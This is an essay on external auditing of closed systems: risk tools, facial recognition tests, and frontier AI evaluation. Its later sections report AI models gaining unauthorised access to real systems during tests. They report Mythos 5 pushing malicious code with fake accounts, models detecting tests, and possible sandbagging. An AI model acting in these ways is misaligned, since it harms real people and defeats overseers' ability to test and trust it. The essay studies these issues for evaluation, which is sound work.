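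The identity does not determine which measure should be equal across groups. If a high score can keep someone in jail before trial, the false positive rate matters a lot, because it measures how often people who would not have reoffended face that risk. If a high score mainly brings extra help, as some probation tools intend, missing people who need help may be the worse mistake. An evaluator should therefore find out what happens to people with high scores before choosing a measure, and publish all four counts for each group so that readers can calculate the other measures.

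### Criticism of the study

In *Algorithms in the Justice System* (2018), the Royal Statistical Society sides with Northpointe over ProPublica on how to evaluate COMPAS. It argues that COMPAS makes predictions, so evaluators should start from the score and ask how many people with that score reoffended. ProPublica started from the outcome and looked back at the score. The Society compares ProPublica's approach to the prosecutor's fallacy, which confuses the chance of finding the evidence if the defendant is innocent with the chance that the defendant is innocent given the evidence.

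Its example is a dangerous condition that kills 95% of the people who have it, while 5% of everyone else dies. These rates are the same for both sexes, but 10% of men and only 1% of women have the condition. Among those who died, about two-thirds of the men had the condition but only about a sixth of the women. That difference does not show that the condition is a biased predictor of death.

The argument about what a score means is sound. But the Society goes too far when it calls ProPublica's criticisms "ill-founded", because people who would not have reoffended can reasonably object if most of the harm from mistakes falls on their group. The Society also misquotes the disputed false positive rates as 58% and 33% instead of 45% and 23%. It may have confused them with the shares of all Black and white defendants whom COMPAS rated medium or high, which are close to the figures it gives. The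 error doesn't affect the Society's reasoning.

The Society also criticized a series of papers by Hart, Michie and Cooke, who claimed that risk estimates for individuals are too uncertain to be useful. It replied that they had confused uncertainty about what will happen with uncertainty about the probability. Nobody can know whether the next toss of a bent coin will land heads, but after enough tosses anyone can estimate the chance precisely. Similarly, outside evaluators can use records of a large group to check whether the predicted outcome occurs in about 40% of the people to whom a tool assigns a 40% risk, even though the records can't show what any one person will do.

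ProPublica made a clear mistake, which Barenstein (2019) discovered three years later in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*. The journalists had records up to 1 April 2016, so anyone scored after 1 April 2014 had less than two years of follow-up. The journalists correctly removed the people in this group who had not reoffended, but kept those who had. This left 998 extra reoffenders in the data and raised the overall reoffending rate from 36.2% to 45.1%. The base rates of 51% and 39% are therefore also too high.

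The main finding still holds. The problem does not affect the false positive rate, which depends only on people who did not reoffend, and Barenstein found that the false negative rate barely changed. Many researchers had used the data without noticing the problem, but he could find it because ProPublica had published the files. Outside evaluators seldom have a supplier to check their work, so they need to let others check it.

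The argument about race also drew attention away from a disparity between men and women that is harder to defend under Northpointe's own standard. ProPublica found that, among people rated high risk, 47.5% of women and 61.2% of men reoffended within two years. A high score therefore indicated a lower chance of reoffending for women than for men. The Royal Statistical Society, citing a later analysis, accepts that COMPAS was biased against women. Northpointe sold a separate version for women, but Broward County did not use it.

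### Inferring the formula from outside

Comparing scores with outcomes shows how often a tool is wrong, but not why. ProPublica looked for reasons by fitting a statistical model to the scores, and found that Black defendants were 45% more likely than white defendants to get a medium or high score, even after adjusting for age, sex, criminal record and later reoffending. Rudin, Wang and Coker (2018), in *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction*, doubted this and tried to reconstruct part of the formula behind the scores.

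Northpointe's documentation describes a weighted sum, in which each extra year of age lowers the score by the same amount. The researchers looked for people who should have the lowest possible score for their age, such as those with no criminal history before the current arrest. If the documentation were right, these lowest scores would fall in a straight line as age increased. Instead, each extra year lowered the raw score for general reoffending by 0.056 up to the age of about 33, by 0.032 from then until 50, and by 0.021 after that.

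They then subtracted the effect of age and tested whether knowing a person's race helped to predict the rest of the score. It helped very little; with one method, the typical error fell only from 0.533 to 0.524. They concluded that COMPAS depends at most weakly on race once age and criminal history are taken into account. That is a reasonable hypothesis, but groups can still differ modestly on average even when knowing race improves prediction only slightly.

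ProPublica's published model sorts people into three age bands, so Rudin and colleagues are not quite right to blame its result on an assumption that age has a straight-line effect. The bands are still crude, since they group a 26-year-old with a 44-year-old, and modeling age more finely might well have reduced the apparent effect of race.

The researchers also could not explain much of the score. They had none of the 22 questionnaire items about work, education and drug use. Some people with long criminal records had the lowest possible score, and only Northpointe could check whether staff had typed in the wrong data, the software had miscalculated or some unknown factor had lowered the score.

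Outsiders can get even the number of inputs wrong. Rudin and colleagues and the Royal Statistical Society both describe COMPAS as using 137 items. Northpointe (now trading as equivant) objected in its *Official Response to Science Advances*, a reply to another paper, that most of these items identify a person's needs and do not affect the risk score. This fits the breakdown that Rudin and colleagues give, in which each of the two reoffending scores uses 26 items and two ages.

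Evaluators in England and Wales could not copy ProPublica's method, because they have no public database of named people's arrests and convictions to match with scores. But calculating error rates doesn't require names, so an evaluator could use freedom of information law to ask the Ministry of Justice for the four counts in ProPublica's table for each ethnic group and sex. The ministry has already matched scores to reoffending for its own validation studies, so it may well hold these figures or be able to produce them within the law's cost limit.

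### VioGén: protection orders in place of scores

In Spain, an evaluator had to work without any scores. When a woman reports violence by a partner or former partner, police there use a system called VioGén to estimate the risk that he will attack her again. An officer marks 35 risk indicators as present or absent, and a formula assigns the case one of five risk levels, from "unappreciated" (negligible) to extreme. The level affects how much police protection she gets.

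Eticas, an organisation that audits algorithms, asked Spain's interior ministry for information in 2018 and got a meeting only after a member of Congress helped. Eticas offered a free, confidential audit. According to its report, *The External Audit of the VioGén System* (2022), officials welcomed the idea but never acted on it or granted access to the original data. Eticas therefore worked with the Ana Bella Foundation, which supports survivors, and used two substitutes for that data.

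The first was a public record of women killed by partners or former partners, kept by the body that governs Spain's judges. In the areas that used VioGén, 126 of the women killed between 2009 and 2019 had gone to the police. The record did not include their VioGén levels, so Eticas instead looked at whether each woman had a protection order. It counted the 71 women without one as cases that VioGén had missed. Of the women with children, 48% had an order, compared with 29% of the women without children. Eticas concluded that VioGén systematically gave women without children lower risk scores.

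The data cannot support that conclusion. Judges grant protection orders, so a woman could have a high score and no order, or a low score and an order. Only 21 of the women had no children, and a simple significance test on the published counts gives a p-value of about 0.1, so chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about one time in ten. Eticas acknowledged that the sample was small, that the data reflected judges' decisions as well as the algorithm, and that none of the 13 factors in VioGén's homicide scale concerned children. Because the data cover only women who died, nobody can use them to calculate how often VioGén raised false alarms.

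The second substitute was interviews with 31 women who had been through the system, plus a survey of seven lawyers. The interviews produced better evidence because the women described what they had seen for themselves. Over 80% of them reported problems with the questionnaire. Some had answered it in shock, soon after an attack, and one had an anxiety attack during the questions and went to hospital. Another said police in one city had refused her complaint and told her to go back to her own country. Police in a second city accepted it, and VioGén rated her high risk. About a third of the women did not know their risk level.

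Eticas found the women through a survivors' network, so the percentages may not hold for everyone. But a validation study could easily miss these problems, since it would take the officers' answers as given and leave out women whom police had turned away. The homicide record also showed that 73% of the women killed had never reported the man to the police, so VioGén could not have protected them. This finding did not depend on any substitute for the scores.

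*An algorithm told police she was safe then her husband killed her* (2024), a New York Times investigation carried by The Star, used better data. A judicial review of 98 killings recorded the women's risk levels, and VioGén had rated 55 of the women at negligible or low risk. What this shows about VioGén depends on how many women get those ratings. Eticas estimated that in 2021 only about one in seven women who went to the police received a medium rating or higher. If that was typical, the other 43 deaths came from about a seventh of the women, who were nearly five times as likely to be killed as women with lower ratings. The comparison is rough because the figures cover different years and higher ratings brought more protection, but it suggests that VioGén can rank risk to some extent.

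Officers also accept the system's rating about 95% of the time, so a woman whose rating is wrong cannot count on them to correct it.

In January 2025, The Star's *Spain overhauls domestic violence system after criticism* reported that the government had made reforms, including personalised protection plans for some victims. These came nearly three years after Eticas published its audit and about six months after the newspaper investigation, so it is hard to tell how much either contributed. The ministry did not open the system to outsiders in the way Eticas wanted. BBC's *Police algorithm said Lina was at 'medium' risk. Then she was killed* reported that academics had seldom received VioGén data and that there had still been no independent audit of the algorithm.

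### RisCanvi: one audit without the data and one with it

Catalonia's prisons have used a tool called RisCanvi since 2009 to estimate prisoners' risk of reoffending, and the result goes into reports for judges who decide on parole. AlgorithmWatch's *In Catalonia, the RisCanvi algorithm helps decide whether inmates are paroled* quotes a justice official, Jordi Camps, confirming that the tool had gone eleven years without an external audit.

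Eticas audited RisCanvi without the justice department's data. It interviewed prisoners, lawyers and psychologists, and compared the tool's risk factors with a public dataset on 3,600 people released in 2015. In *Automating (In)Justice*, Eticas concluded that the tool was unreliable and unfair, that the links between its risk factors were arbitrary, that many prisoners did not know their classification, and that staff changed the result in fewer than 5% of cases.

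*Algorithm used in Catalan prisons has 'substantial deficiencies,' audit finds* (Desmarais, 2024) reports that the justice department did not reply in time to a request for comment. Antonio Andrés Pueyo, the psychologist whose team at the University of Barcelona developed RisCanvi, said that it reduced mistakes about whom to release and had changed a lot since 2015. From 2016 it gave separate results for different kinds of reoffending, which he thought had reduced the number of false alarms. He may be right about the false alarms, but Eticas could not test this without newer public data.

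The Spanish firm Dribia, on the other hand, had the department's data for 2015 to 2020. Desmarais reports that it found no "serious discriminatory biases" by age, sex or nationality. It did find that RisCanvi failed to flag prisoners under 30 who had been violent in prison as likely to reoffend, and that it underestimated the risk that women and young people would harm themselves. The summary, *Auditoria de l'algorisme RisCanvi*, adds that the full version of the tool raised more false alarms about people convicted of property offences.

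The two audits do not directly contradict each other, because a tool can treat men and women equally even if prisoners do not know about it. But they differ in how useful they would be to a prison service. Dribia could tell officials which predictions were wrong and for whom. Eticas could tell them that prisoners and staff did not understand the tool, but critics could dismiss the data behind its general verdict on reliability as out of date.

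Persistent outsiders did get more information later. GAIP's *Resolució 404/2024* (2024), a decision by Catalonia's access-to-information commission, concerned the Civio foundation's request for information about RisCanvi. After Civio complained in February 2024 that it had received no answer, the department belatedly handed over the material. In a separate account, Journalismfund.eu's *Europe's decision machines* describes journalists who used previously undisclosed technical details to recreate the algorithm. They had a much firmer basis than Rudin and colleagues, who had to guess the COMPAS formula from its scores.

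### Testing frontier models through ordinary accounts

Unlike all of these evaluators, an outsider testing a frontier model can query it directly. ProPublica could not run COMPAS on an invented defendant, but anyone with an account can put thousands of questions to a model, change one detail at a time and repeat each question to see how much the answers vary. For example, an evaluator could ask for bail advice under different names and count how often the advice changes.

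If a safeguard holds in 300 randomly chosen attempts of a certain kind, the evaluator can be about 95% confident that it fails in less than 1% of such attempts. But people trying to break a safeguard don't choose their attempts at random. They reuse and share whatever works, so the result may reveal little about how well the safeguard works against them.

Testing through public access has found serious flaws. In *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (2023), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues asked ChatGPT to repeat a single word forever. After a while, the model sometimes stopped and output passages from its training data, including people's contact details. The researchers spent about $200 on queries. They told OpenAI about the flaw and waited 90 days before publishing.

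Such tests can easily break a developer's terms of service, which typically forbid getting round safeguards or reverse-engineering the model. The evaluator may lose the account partway through a study or, at worst, be sued. Midjourney, which makes an image generator, banned the artist Reid Southen after he showed that it could reproduce frames from well-known films. Developers have good reason to suspend suspicious accounts quickly, because they cannot easily tell a researcher who asks about nerve agents from someone who wants to make one, but they can use the same power to shut out critics.

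Suppliers of justice tools had less control over outside tests than frontier AI developers do. ProPublica analysed scores that were already in the sheriff's files, where Northpointe, the supplier, could not alter or withdraw them. A frontier developer can see an evaluator's prompts as they arrive, block those that expose problems, and change the model before anyone else can repeat the test. Evaluators should therefore save every prompt and answer with its date and the exact model name, and ask someone with a separate account to reproduce the main results before reporting them.

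### Safe harbours and flaw disclosure

*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre et al., 2024) proposes that developers make two promises to researchers who test in good faith. The legal promise is not to sue them if they follow agreed rules, such as protecting users' privacy and reporting flaws responsibly. The technical promise is not to suspend their accounts because of the research.

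The second promise is harder to keep, because bad actors would also claim to be researchers. Longpre and colleagues suggested that universities or other trusted bodies could vet researchers on the developer's behalf, or that suspended researchers could appeal to someone independent. Under either arrangement, the developer would not decide alone. Vetting by universities would suit academics better than journalists or survivors' groups, so an appeals process would probably protect a wider range of evaluators. A developer's promise also can't protect researchers who break the law or are sued by someone else.

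*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), by Longpre and a larger group, adds a proposal for reporting flaws in AI systems. Researchers would fill in a standard form identifying the affected system and explaining how to reproduce the flaw. Developers would accept reports about a broad range of problems, not only conventional security holes. A coordination centre would pass each report to everyone who needed it, because a trick that defeats one company's model often works on competitors' models too.

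Criminal justice could use a similar coordination centre. After the first report of the LS/CMI fault, Scottish officials took over a month to realise that it affected other users. A centre would have had a list of everyone using the software.

Developers have adopted only parts of these proposals. After seeing an early draft of the first paper, OpenAI extended its safe harbour in 2024 to cover research on model vulnerabilities and academic research on model safety. Anthropic has paid outsiders to find ways round its safeguards, but limited at least the early rounds to people it invited. Google relaunched its reward programme for AI flaws in 2025 but excluded jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its safeguards), directing users to report them through the product instead. No large developer appears to have handed decisions about researchers' accounts to an independent body by late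 2026.

The EU's Code of Practice comes closest to a shared safe harbour. Developers that sign its safety chapter agree to give some independent evaluators free access to their most capable released models, and not to retaliate against them, legally or technically, for good-faith testing and publication. Developers can normally delay publication by no more than 30 working days. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral, OpenAI and xAI have signed the chapter, but Meta refused to sign the Code. Developers set the criteria for choosing these evaluators, so the promise does not clearly protect a researcher who pays for an account and starts testing without being selected.

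### What an ordinary account cannot reach

A safe harbour protects evaluators but gives them nothing more to test. Customers still cannot try a model before its release. Diakopoulos (2026), in *Auditing AI Behavior*, notes that outsiders can take part in audits at that stage only if the developer invites them or the law requires it. The public version refuses many dangerous requests, which leaves the model's capabilities untested. The model may also detect that it is being tested.

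A customer also cannot see how a developer uses its models internally. An agent that works on the developer's own research may have access to the developer's computers and to models that nobody outside has used.

Data on outcomes is harder to get for frontier AI than it was in Broward County, where the court clerk recorded new charges for reasons unconnected with COMPAS. If a chatbot persuades someone to stop taking their medicine, or helps a fraudster write more convincing letters, no public record links the harm to the conversation. The developer has the conversation but usually doesn't know what happened next, and a hospital or police force that knows about the harm may not know that a chatbot was involved.

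Evaluators can fill part of this gap by asking users to donate their conversations. Diakopoulos considers donated data more realistic than data from simulated users, at least for research on social media feeds. However, as with the VioGén interviews, the people who agree to take part may differ from those who do not. For example, someone who used a chatbot to plan a crime is unlikely to volunteer.

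## Testing a closed system on the evaluator's own data

Outsiders who work without the owner's help have to rely on court records, interviews or donated conversations. They can learn more if the owner lets them run the system on data they have prepared. In such a sealed test, the owner keeps the system's workings secret, but the evaluator chooses the inputs and knows the right answers in advance. The best-documented UK examples are the National Physical Laboratory's tests of police facial recognition.

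This software compares a picture of a face with stored photographs and gives each pair a similarity score. It is easier to test than a risk tool because the evaluator knows at once whether a match is right and doesn't have to wait two years to see who reoffends.

### The Cognitec test

When UK police have a picture of an unknown suspect, often from CCTV or a doorbell camera, they can search for the face among about 19 million custody photographs in the Police National Database. The government's *Summary* (2025) of the test puts the number of searches at about 25,000 a month. The software comes from the German company Cognitec. The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) explains how the laboratory tested it:

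1. It used pictures of 401 people who had consented, most of them from agencies for actors and extras and the rest young police cadets. Staff had photographed each person several times, in the style of a custody photograph and with phones and ordinary cameras. The participants also took selfies.
2. It added about 180,000 real custody photographs from the Metropolitan Police as "filler", to stand in for everyone else in a police database. The filler had about 30,000 photographs for each sex in each of three ethnic groups.
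3. It ran 3,513 searches for people whose own custody-style photograph was in the collection. The right answer was that photograph.
4. It ran another 3,914 searches with the person's own photograph left out. The right answer was nobody.

In the third step, the software ranked the right photograph first in 3,510 of the 3,513 searches. But it always ranks some photograph first, even when none of them shows the person being searched for. To limit false matches, police can set a threshold, a minimum score that a photograph must reach before the software returns it.

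The laboratory measured two rates at each threshold. The true positive identification rate is the share of searches for someone in the collection that return the right photograph. The false positive identification rate is the share of searches for someone not in the collection that return any photograph.

| Threshold | True positive identification rate | False positive identification rate | White | Asian | Black |
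|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 0.2% | 0.6% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 2.7% | 0.04% | 4.0% | 5.5% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 13.1% | 2.4% | 18.6% | 23.7% |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 32.6% | 11.6% | 43.7% | 51.0% |

The last three columns give the false positive identification rate by the ethnicity of the person in the search picture. The software's false matches are usually of people of the same ethnicity and sex as that person. A high rate for Black subjects therefore mainly exposes to suspicion other Black people whose photographs are in the database.

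At a threshold of 0.8, nearly all the false matches for Black subjects involved women. The false match rate was 9.9% for Black women and 0.4% for Black men. The 0.04% rate for white subjects seems to come from a single person, because its standard error is as large as the rate itself. The gap between white subjects and the others is far too big to be due to chance, but its exact size is unreliable.

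Raising the threshold to 0.9 eliminated the false matches and the disparity in them, but the software missed more of the people it should have found. Those misses were also uneven, with 13% of searches failing for Black subjects, compared with 9% for white and 2% for Asian subjects. This second disparity is probably less serious for the people concerned, since a missed match mostly harms the investigation.

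### Why the threshold matters as much as the algorithm

Lowering Cognitec's threshold from 0.85 to 0.8 lets it find the right person in another 1.6% of searches, but increases the false positive identification rate more than tenfold. A laboratory cannot decide for police whether that is worthwhile, because it depends on how they weigh missing a suspect against putting an innocent person on a list of candidates.

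The government's summary does not state the threshold that police were using, but it reports that the software found the right person in over 99% of searches at that threshold. In the test, the software reached 99% only at thresholds of about 0.8 or below. Police were therefore probably using a threshold in the range where results differed sharply between ethnic groups.

The Home Office has since chosen an algorithm from the French company Idemia for a new national service. The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm* (2025) describes a test on the same photographs. Every correct match scored at least 3,981 and every wrong one at most 3,051, so any threshold between those scores gave no false or missed matches. At a threshold of 2,010, however, the false positive identification rate was 5%, higher than Cognitec's rate at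 a threshold of 0.8. A police force that switched to the better algorithm could therefore get more false matches than before if it set the threshold too low.

The perfect result also slightly overstates the system's accuracy, because the laboratory used the same searches to find the best range and to measure the errors within it. New photographs could produce scores that fall inside the gap. Confirming the result would require a second set of people.

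Suppliers use different scoring scales, so a threshold that suits one product cannot be applied to another. Biometric Update's *Evaluations of Corsight live facial recognition follow Essex Police pause* reports that Essex Police, which uses Corsight's software, had planned to set its threshold "at 0.6 or above" to treat ethnic groups equally. The campaign group Big Brother Watch pointed out that this figure came from the laboratory's test of NEC's software. Essex's operational threshold for Corsight is 55.

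### Four tests, three of them after deployment

The laboratory's test of NEC's software came first. *Facial Recognition Technology in Law Enforcement Equitability Study* (Mansfield, 2023) evaluated a newer version of the software at issue in the Bridges case. To test live recognition, participants walked past police cameras in London and Cardiff about ten times each, among the ordinary crowd, and staff scanned a badge after each walk. The laboratory later used the software to compare the video with its own collection of photographs. Because it had counted every walk, it could calculate the false positive rate that South Wales Police could not give the court.

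The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026) reused the same videos.

| Software | Type of search and threshold | True positive identification rate | False positive identification rate | Timing of the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NEC, 2023 | Live video, 0.6 | 89% | 0.30% | After two forces had deployed it |
| Cognitec, 2025 | Still pictures, 0.8 | 99.0% | 2.7% | After national deployment |
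| Idemia, 2025 | Still pictures, 3,500 | 100% | 0% | After the Home Office chose it, before deployment |
| Corsight, 2026 | Live video, 55 | 89% | 0.17% | After Essex Police had deployed it |

All these rates are for collections of about 180,000 photographs. The live results cannot be compared with the others because a person walking through a crowd is harder to recognise than a person in a still photograph.

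None of the four tests seems to have come before the choice of product. According to the government's *Summary* (2025) of the Idemia test, the Home Office had already compared bidders' algorithms in its own test environment, so that purchase depended partly on measured performance. Science & Technology in Policing's *Operational Testing of Facial Recognition Technology* (2023) says that the Metropolitan and South Wales forces already knew from tests by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology that NEC's algorithm performed well, but did not know how well it performed in their own operations.

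Cognitec's software is the worst case of late testing. Police gained the ability to search the national database by face in 2013 and received an upgrade in 2021, but the government didn't commission the independent test until winter 2023 or publish the results until December 2025. By then Cognitec was on version 5.9. A Cognitec manager told Biometric Update, for its article *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software*, that upgrades since version 5.5 had improved accuracy and greatly reduced bias. The laboratory was still right to test version 5.5, because police were using it.

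The Corsight test shows how easily a small number of errors can be mistaken for evidence of fairness. At threshold 55, the laboratory recorded seven false alerts from three people (an Asian man, a Black man and a Black woman). It noted that this was too few to reveal differences between groups. But its criteria count a system as equitable if the differences are not statistically significant, so it classed the software as equitable at that threshold. At threshold 50, there were 21 false alerts from ten people, and the differences became significant. In *Live Facial Recognition* (2026), Essex Police relied partly on the laboratory's verdict in expressing confidence that a threshold of 55 was fair. A more cautious reading is that the test did not establish whether the software was fair at that threshold.

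The value of a sealed test also depends on how closely the test material resembles what the system handles in real use. The laboratory's photographers usually took another picture if the first was blurred or the person's eyes were shut, and they took all the pictures of each person within a day or two. Mansfield acknowledged that the software might do worse on poorer images, and that older reference photographs would probably make recognition harder. CCTV images are often poor, and a custody photograph may be ten years old.

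When University of Cambridge researchers tested Corsight with paid actors in Essex, it recognised 50.7% of the people on the watchlist at threshold 55, Biometric Update reports, compared with 89% in the laboratory's replay. False alerts were rare in both tests. The two tests used different people and footage, and the laboratory did not test Essex's cameras or how officers had positioned them. A force that wants to know how many wanted people it will find should probably give more weight to the test on its own streets.

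### What zero errors prove

None of the 3,914 searches for absent people produced a false match with Cognitec at 0.9, or with Idemia in its best range. The true rate could still be above zero. If each search has a chance p of a false match, the chance of getting none in n independent searches is (1 − p)^n. The upper limit at 95% confidence is the value of p that makes this equal to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

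For 3,914 searches, the limit is 3/3,914, or about 0.08%. If the true rate were higher, the chance of a clean result would have been below 5%.

But the searches were not independent, because the laboratory used roughly ten pictures of each person, and some faces are much more prone to false matches than others. In the NEC test, one participant's pictures scored above 0.6 against five different strangers. In the extreme case, either all of a person's pictures produce false matches or none do, so ten searches for that person provide no more information than one search. There are then only 401 independent trials, and the limit rises to 3/401, or about 0.75%.

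The true limit is probably between these two. At Cognitec's 0.8 threshold, the laboratory reported a standard error of 0.5 percentage points for the overall false positive identification rate. If the 3,914 searches had been independent, it would have been about 0.26 points. This suggests the searches were equivalent to about 1,000 independent ones, which would put the limit near 0.3%. The limit is much higher for smaller groups. The test included only 60 Black women, so the cautious calculation gives 5% for them.

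A larger database also produces more false matches, because every extra photograph is another chance of one. The laboratory's collection had about 180,000 photographs, while the police database has about 19 million. In its live tests, the laboratory assumes that small error rates rise in proportion to the number of photographs. On that assumption, even the optimistic limit of 0.08% becomes about 8% for a search of the full database. The mix of photographs differs too. The laboratory used equal numbers from each group, but white men account for most arrests, so they are probably over-represented in the police database by comparison and would face more false matches than the test suggests.

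### Rare failures of frontier models

The same rule applies to frontier models, where the worst failures may be very rare. A model that carries out 100 million tasks a day and does something disastrous once in a million tasks would do so 100 times a day. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below one in a million, an evaluator would need about three million independent runs without a failure. That may be feasible for short questions but is much less so for agents, whose runs can each last hours.

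Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports a search of about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests in which the company thought its Claude models could have reached the internet. Anthropic found three in which a model had gained unauthorised access to a real organisation's systems, or about one in 47,000. An evaluator who checked 1,000 of these transcripts at random would have had a 98% chance of finding none of the three. They could then have concluded only that the rate was below 0.3%, which is about 140 times the rate Anthropic found.

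Anthropic later found a fourth incident in transcripts that its first search had missed. All four happened in tests built by the same outside partner. The partner told the model it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected it. The 141,000 transcripts were therefore even less independent than the laboratory's searches. An evaluator could have read 100,000 transcripts from other partners' tests and still learned almost nothing about this problem.

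A failure may be common in certain scenarios. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested whether Claude Mythos 5 could retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The institute had deliberately left internet access on. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs the model took actions outside the scope of the test that affected real people or organisations. If none of the 43 runs had failed, the upper limit on the failure rate would still have been about 7%. An evaluator with a fixed budget should therefore usually try many different scenarios a few times each before running one scenario thousands of times.

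The laboratory partly avoided the problem of rare errors by making them more common. For the NEC test, it used a collection about 20 times as large as any watchlist police had used, tried lenient thresholds, and scaled the results down. Evaluators can similarly put a frontier model under unusual pressure, for example by giving it a goal it can reach only by breaking a rule. But they have no equivalent of the laboratory's scaling rule, so they can't convert a failure rate under pressure into a rate for ordinary use.

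### Testing a frontier model before release

Evaluators who test a frontier model before release often work much as the laboratory does. The developer gives them an interface to the model, and they run their own tasks on it without access to the weights. The UK AI Security Institute studied more than 30 frontier systems in its first two years or so, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. It examined, among other things, their abilities in cybersecurity, chemistry and biology.

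In the NEC test, the laboratory could run searches without sending its photographs to NEC, because the Metropolitan Police supplied a server and a software licence. Frontier AI developers, by contrast, are reluctant to hand over a model's weights, so an evaluator's questions usually go to the developer's own computers. The developer could read the questions or train a later model on them, which would spoil the test for future use. The access agreement should forbid both as far as possible, and the evaluator can hold some questions back for the next model.

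Suppliers helped the laboratory automate its tests. NEC wrote a program, to the laboratory's specification, to run thousands of searches without an operator, and Idemia provided a script for the same purpose. An evaluator who uses such a program should also run a few of the same searches through the system that officers use, in case the two give different scores. Likewise, an evaluator who tests a frontier model through a special interface from the developer should repeat a few of the tests through the interface that ordinary users have.

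### When a model suspects a test

The biggest difference is that a frontier model may detect that it is being tested. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) distinguishes awareness that a model puts into words from awareness visible only in its internal activations. An evaluator with only an interface can observe at most the first kind, and only if the developer shows them the model's written reasoning.

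That evidence may also be getting less useful. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports from the institute's pre-release testing that several of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening.

As cheema notes, Anthropic reported evaluation awareness in 43% of the transcripts from its automated behavioural tests of Claude Mythos 5.2, up from 32–36% for three earlier Claude models. Anthropic used tools that read the model's internal activations, and counted only tests in which awareness seemed to shape a substantive choice. The model may suspect a test more often than that, because it can do so without acting on the suspicion.

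A clean result could be much weaker evidence if the model often suspects it is being tested. Suppose a model behaves well in all of 1,000 independent runs but suspects a test in 900 of them. If suspicion makes no difference to its behaviour, the upper limit on its failure rate is 3/1,000, or 0.3%. If it always behaves well when suspicious, only the other 100 runs are evidence of how it behaves when it suspects nothing, and the upper limit on its failure rate in that situation is 3/100, or 3%. The evaluator therefore needs to know how much suspicion changes behaviour, and cheema's main complaint is that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of this.

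A model's suspicion that it is being tested can also make its behaviour worse. AISI (2026) describes the most serious run from its July test, in which Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to press the project's maintainer to accept it. No harm resulted. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in a simulation. The model often reasoned, with invalid justifications, that its targets were simulated too. It also frequently attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people.

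Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators treat such behaviour as important evidence of a failure, even if the model thought that nobody real was involved. This seems right, because a model could also wrongly decide that people are simulated outside a test, and behave the same way. Good behaviour deserves less trust when the model suspects a test, because a model that is hiding something would also behave well.

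Newer Claude models behaved better than Mythos 5 in this scenario, but XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether better training or awareness of being tested explains the improvement. An evaluator can gather some evidence through an interface by comparing the model's behavior on more and less realistic versions of the same task. But the model may still suspect that it is being tested in the realistic version, and making a task more realistic can also make it harder or more tempting. Examining the model's internal activations may help, though that requires more access than a sealed test allows.

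Evaluation awareness matters less for tests of whether a model can do something, because a success shows the ability even if the model detected the test. A failure becomes even harder to interpret, because the model might have deliberately underperformed (sandbagging). Capability tests are therefore still good evidence that a model is dangerous, but they have become less reliable as evidence that it is safe. Tests of filters that work separately from the model are also fairly robust, because whether the model detects the test does not affect whether a filter blocks a given answer.

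A face-matching program does not have this problem. It turns each face into a set of numbers and calculates how similar two sets are. The same version with the same settings does the same calculation for a laboratory as for a police officer. A supplier could in principle write software that detects a test, as Volkswagen did to pass emissions tests on its diesel cars. But someone would have to add that feature deliberately, and an evaluator could look for it by running some of the test photographs through a police force's live system. A frontier model can become evaluation-aware through training even if nobody at the developer wants it to.

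## Inspecting source code that a supplier calls a trade secret

An evaluator can search a program's source code, the human-readable instructions that programmers write, for a hidden rule like the one Volkswagen used to recognise emissions tests. Reading the code can also show why a program gives a wrong answer, which a sealed test seldom does. Suppliers often refuse to disclose the code, saying it is a trade secret.

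### Why suppliers keep trade secrets

A trade secret is information that gives a business an advantage because its competitors don't have it. It doesn't have to be registered, and it stays protected for as long as the owner keeps it confidential. A patent, by contrast, requires the inventor to publish the invention in return for a temporary monopoly. Rebecca Wexler, in *Life, Liberty, and Trade Secrets* (2018), expects suppliers of justice software to depend more on secrecy, partly because a 2014 US Supreme Court ruling made software harder to patent.

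Suppliers have a reasonable case for secrecy. A company may spend years building and testing a tool, and a rival that copied the code could undercut it, having paid for none of that work. If this happened often, fewer companies would invest. Suppliers can also argue that people will cheat if they know the formula. Daily heroin use adds seven points on the scale proposed for OASys, so a daily user who knows this has a reason to deny it.

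The argument about cheating is weaker for age and criminal record, which nobody can change by knowing the formula. Both arguments are mainly about publication, so they give a supplier much less reason to refuse one expert who has no stake in a competitor and has promised to keep the code confidential.

### Wexler's case against a special privilege

In the law of evidence, a privilege is a right to withhold relevant information from a court. At least 21 US states have written a trade secret privilege into their evidence rules. Wexler argues that this privilege should not exist in criminal cases. Without it, the owner could not refuse to hand the material over, but a judge could still issue a protective order, as judges do for a witness's medical records. Such an order limits who may see the material and what they may do with it. Some suppliers have refused to hand material over even when the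 defence offered to accept a protective order.

Part of her argument is historical. The law professor Pamela Samuelson, who reviewed the article for Jotwell, explains that American courts at first recognised no such privilege, because they cared more about finding the truth than about protecting a witness's commercial secrets. California was the first state to have one for criminal cases, in 1991, and its legislators wanted to keep secrets from the public, not from defendants. An appeal court first used the privilege against a defendant in 2015, when it denied Martell Chubbs's lawyer the source code of a DNA program.

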